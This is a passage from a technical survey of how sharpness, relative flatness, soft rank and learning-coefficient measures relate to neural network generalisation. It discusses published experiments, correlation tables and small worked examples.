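Within each group, sharpness mostly followed the learning rate, with higher learning rates giving flatter networks. Higher learning rates also often improve generalisation when training a ResNet from scratch, so sharpness correlates positively with test error. When fine-tuning CLIP, however, a high learning rate damages features that the model learned from a much larger dataset and that help it with unusual images, so the correlation is negative.

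The same reversal appears with relative flatness, which multiplies curvature by the size of the weights. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) derives an exact formula for it in the last layer of a convolutional network. The study fine-tuned 84 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. Higher values, meaning sharper minima, went with larger generalisation gaps, with an ordinary correlation of 0.58 and a rank correlation of 0.76. The correlations were weaker for DenseNet-121 (0.49 and 0.44) and very weak for VGG-16 (0.08 and 0.12).

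They then trained 20 networks with each of four kinds of data augmentation. The table gives the averages, with the gap as a difference in accuracy.

| Augmentation | Relative flatness (lower is flatter) | Generalisation gap | Rank correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 0.265 | 0.58 |
| Basic | 4.33 | 0.179 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 4.69 | 0.178 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 5.04 | 0.194 | 0.73 |

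Within each group, flatter networks generalised better. Between groups, the networks trained without augmentation were the flattest and had by far the largest gap.

The formula suggests a reason. For each class, it multiplies the squared size of the class's weights, the squared size of the features, and p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that class. If a two-class network becomes more confident, so that p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 with the other factors unchanged, the measure falls to about a ninth of its value. A network trained without augmentation can memorise its training images and become very confident about them, which makes it look flat. Taleghani and colleagues, unlike Jiang and colleagues, did not stop training at a fixed loss, so differences in confidence may also account for some of the correlation within groups.

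These results do not show what invariance contributed, because they include correlations for relative flatness but not for the plain Hessian trace. The measure is also less invariant than Taleghani and colleagues suggest when they describe it as invariant to rescaling single neurons. It multiplies the total size of the weights by the total size of the features, and rescaling one feature can change that product, as in the two-unit example in Section 4.

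They also tested flatness as a signal for when to stop training. Stopping when the validation loss levelled off took 40 epochs on average and gave a test accuracy of 79.7%. The flatness rule did not trigger in any of the 40 runs, so those networks trained for the full 100 epochs and reached 81.6%. The experiment therefore compares shorter training with longer training and provides little evidence about flatness.

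Intervening on flatness gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Taleghani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Han and others of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises much later. Around the time it generalises, the network usually also shows neural collapse, where its features for each class cluster tightly around one point. Han's group found that pushing networks away from relatively flat solutions delayed generalisation considerably, while manipulating neural collapse did not. This suggests that relative flatness, or something that changes with it, affects how quickly networks generalise. But a delay does not show that sharp networks can never generalise, and the experiment as described does not separate relative flatness from ordinary flatness.

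### Comparing invariant and ordinary sharpness directly

Jang and colleagues compared their information-geometric sharpness, which uses the Fisher matrix, with four other measures on the same networks. The table shows each measure's correlation with the generalisation gap.

| Measure | Invariant under rescaling of | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-geometric sharpness | layers and single units | 0.66 | 0.61 |
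| Hessian trace | neither | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Petzka and colleagues | layers | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Rangamani and colleagues | layers | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | layers and single units | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The new measure came first on both datasets, but its lead over the Hessian trace was only 0.05 and 0.07. The trace, the only measure in the table without any invariance, did better than the three remaining measures on MNIST and two of them on CIFAR-10. If invariance were the main reason a measure predicts generalisation well, the trace should have come last.

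The lead may also reflect differences in training loss, because the training losses alone determine information-geometric sharpness in very large networks (Section 5).

Jang and colleagues also trained networks to have low sharpness. One existing method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), lowers the highest loss in a small ball around the weights. ASAM, the method of Kwon and colleagues, does the same with adaptive sharpness. This gives a direct comparison between a non-invariant measure and an invariant one, on seven combinations of network and dataset with three runs each:

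- SAM improved test accuracy over ordinary SGD in all seven cases, by an average of 1.3 percentage points.
- ASAM was better than SAM in five of the seven cases, and the average difference was 0.1 points.
- A method based on Jang and colleagues' own measure was also better than SAM in five cases and by 0.1 points on average.

Almost all of the benefit therefore came from reducing some kind of sharpness, and very little from making the sharpness measure invariant. Even the benefit of SAM does not prove that sharpness determines the generalisation gap, because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, adding a complexity measure to the training objective also changes how the optimiser behaves.

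### Invariant measures can disagree

A simple model shows why invariance cannot settle which measure to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues study networks that compute

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + …,

so that each input has a slope βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the Hessian trace at an exact fit is the sum of all uᵢ² + vᵢ². It changes when we rescale uᵢ and vᵢ. There are several ways to scale the steps in uᵢ and vᵢ so that the result depends only on the slopes, and each gives a different measure. The next table applies three of them to two sets of slopes.

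| Invariant sharpness | Formula | Slopes 2 and 0 | Slopes 1.2 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, balanced steps | Σ∣βᵢ∣ | 2 | 2.4 |
| Worst case, balanced steps | max ∣βᵢ∣ | 2 | 1.2 |
| Average case, steps proportional to the weights | Σβᵢ² | 4 | 2.88 |

The network with one nonzero slope is the flatter of the two under the first measure and the sharper under the others. The useful ranking depends on the task. A low sum of absolute slopes is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, but a low maximum is a better one if all inputs matter about equally.

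Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task with 200 inputs, where 90% of the true slopes were zero. They varied the learning rate and the random starting weights. The first measure in the table had a τ of about 0.8 with test loss, a stronger correlation than the plain Hessian trace had. Invariance clearly helped here, but they knew in advance which invariant measure suited the task. The worst-case measure could rank the networks in nearly the opposite order.

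The flattest network that fits the training data can also generalise badly. Suppose that x₂ always equals 2x₁ in the training data, that x₁² averages 1, and that the right answer is x₂. The functions x₂ and 2x₁ both fit the data exactly. With balanced weights, the Hessian trace is 8 for the network that computes x₂ and 4 for the network that computes 2x₁. No exact fit is flatter than 2x₁, but it fails on any new example where x₂ is not 2x₁. Balancing the weights already removes the rescaling symmetry, so invariance does not prevent this failure. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the flattest solutions can fail to generalise in ReLU networks too.

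### Counting directions instead of adding curvatures

The Hessian trace adds up the curvatures, so one very sharp direction can dominate it. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose the soft rank, which roughly counts the directions that are sharp compared with the weight decay λ:

soft rank = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss without weight decay. A direction contributes nearly 1 if its curvature is much larger than λ, and nearly 0 if it is much smaller. For eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 and a λ of 0.01, the soft rank is 1.50. If the largest eigenvalue rises to 100, the trace increases from 1.01 to 100.01, but the soft rank only increases to 1.51.

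The argument for this measure starts from Takeuchi's criterion (Section 5). With n training examples and weight decay, its estimate of the gap becomes tr(C(H + λI)⁻¹)/n, where C again comes from the gradients on individual examples. Suppose the network is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and that its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. Then C equals H, and the expected gap is the soft rank divided by n.

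The soft rank is not exactly invariant, because λ acts like the damping in Section 5. But as λ approaches zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling does not change. Shoham and colleagues add that weight decay penalises rescaled copies of a network differently, which is similar to Smith and Le's reply in Section 3.

They report that the soft rank estimated the gap more robustly than the measures they compared it with. But they also identify a limit of all measures of this type. If the network is not calibrated, the gap also depends on the ratio of C to H, which we cannot estimate from training data when the network overfits. The ratio is close to zero on the training set because the network makes few mistakes there, but it can be very large on new data if the network makes mistakes with high confidence. Two networks with identical curvature on the training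 set can therefore have very different gaps.

The soft rank is also closely related to estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC). For a quadratic loss, the expected estimate in Section 8 is exactly half the soft rank, with λ replaced by the cutoff γ/(nβ), which depends on the sampler's settings. The exact LLC does not depend on any such cutoff.

### The learning coefficient and test accuracy

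There is less evidence that the LLC predicts generalisation. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy.

We would hope to see this pattern, but a measure without invariance could show it too. Gradient descent with a large step size cannot settle at a sharp minimum (Section 2), so ordinary sharpness should also fall as the learning rate rises. The training settings could cause both the low LLC and the high accuracy, as the learning rate did for adaptive sharpness. A stronger test would vary several settings at once, as Jiang and colleagues did, and compare the LLC with the Hessian trace on the same networks.

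It is also unclear how much the result depends on the invariant quantity itself. The estimator gives too little weight to nearly flat directions (Section 8), so if a higher learning rate makes some directions flatter, the estimate falls even though the exact LLC stays the same. In that case, the estimate partly measures ordinary flatness.

Lau and colleagues also compared two optimisers on MNIST, using networks with 1.9 million parameters. The estimated LLCs were only about 1,000, whereas a regular model of that size would have a learning coefficient of 950,000. The formula for the excess loss of a Bayesian model is λ/n, where n is 60,000 for MNIST's training images. The estimated LLC gives an excess loss of 0.017 nats, which is plausible for an easy task. Half the parameter count gives 15.8 nats, far worse than the 2.3 nats for guessing among ten digits at random. The LLC is therefore a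 more realistic measure of these networks' complexity than the parameter count, although the sampler's cutoff may account for part of the difference. But the formula does not cover a single network trained by gradient descent, and an LLC of about the right size does not show that it predicts which of two such networks will generalise better.
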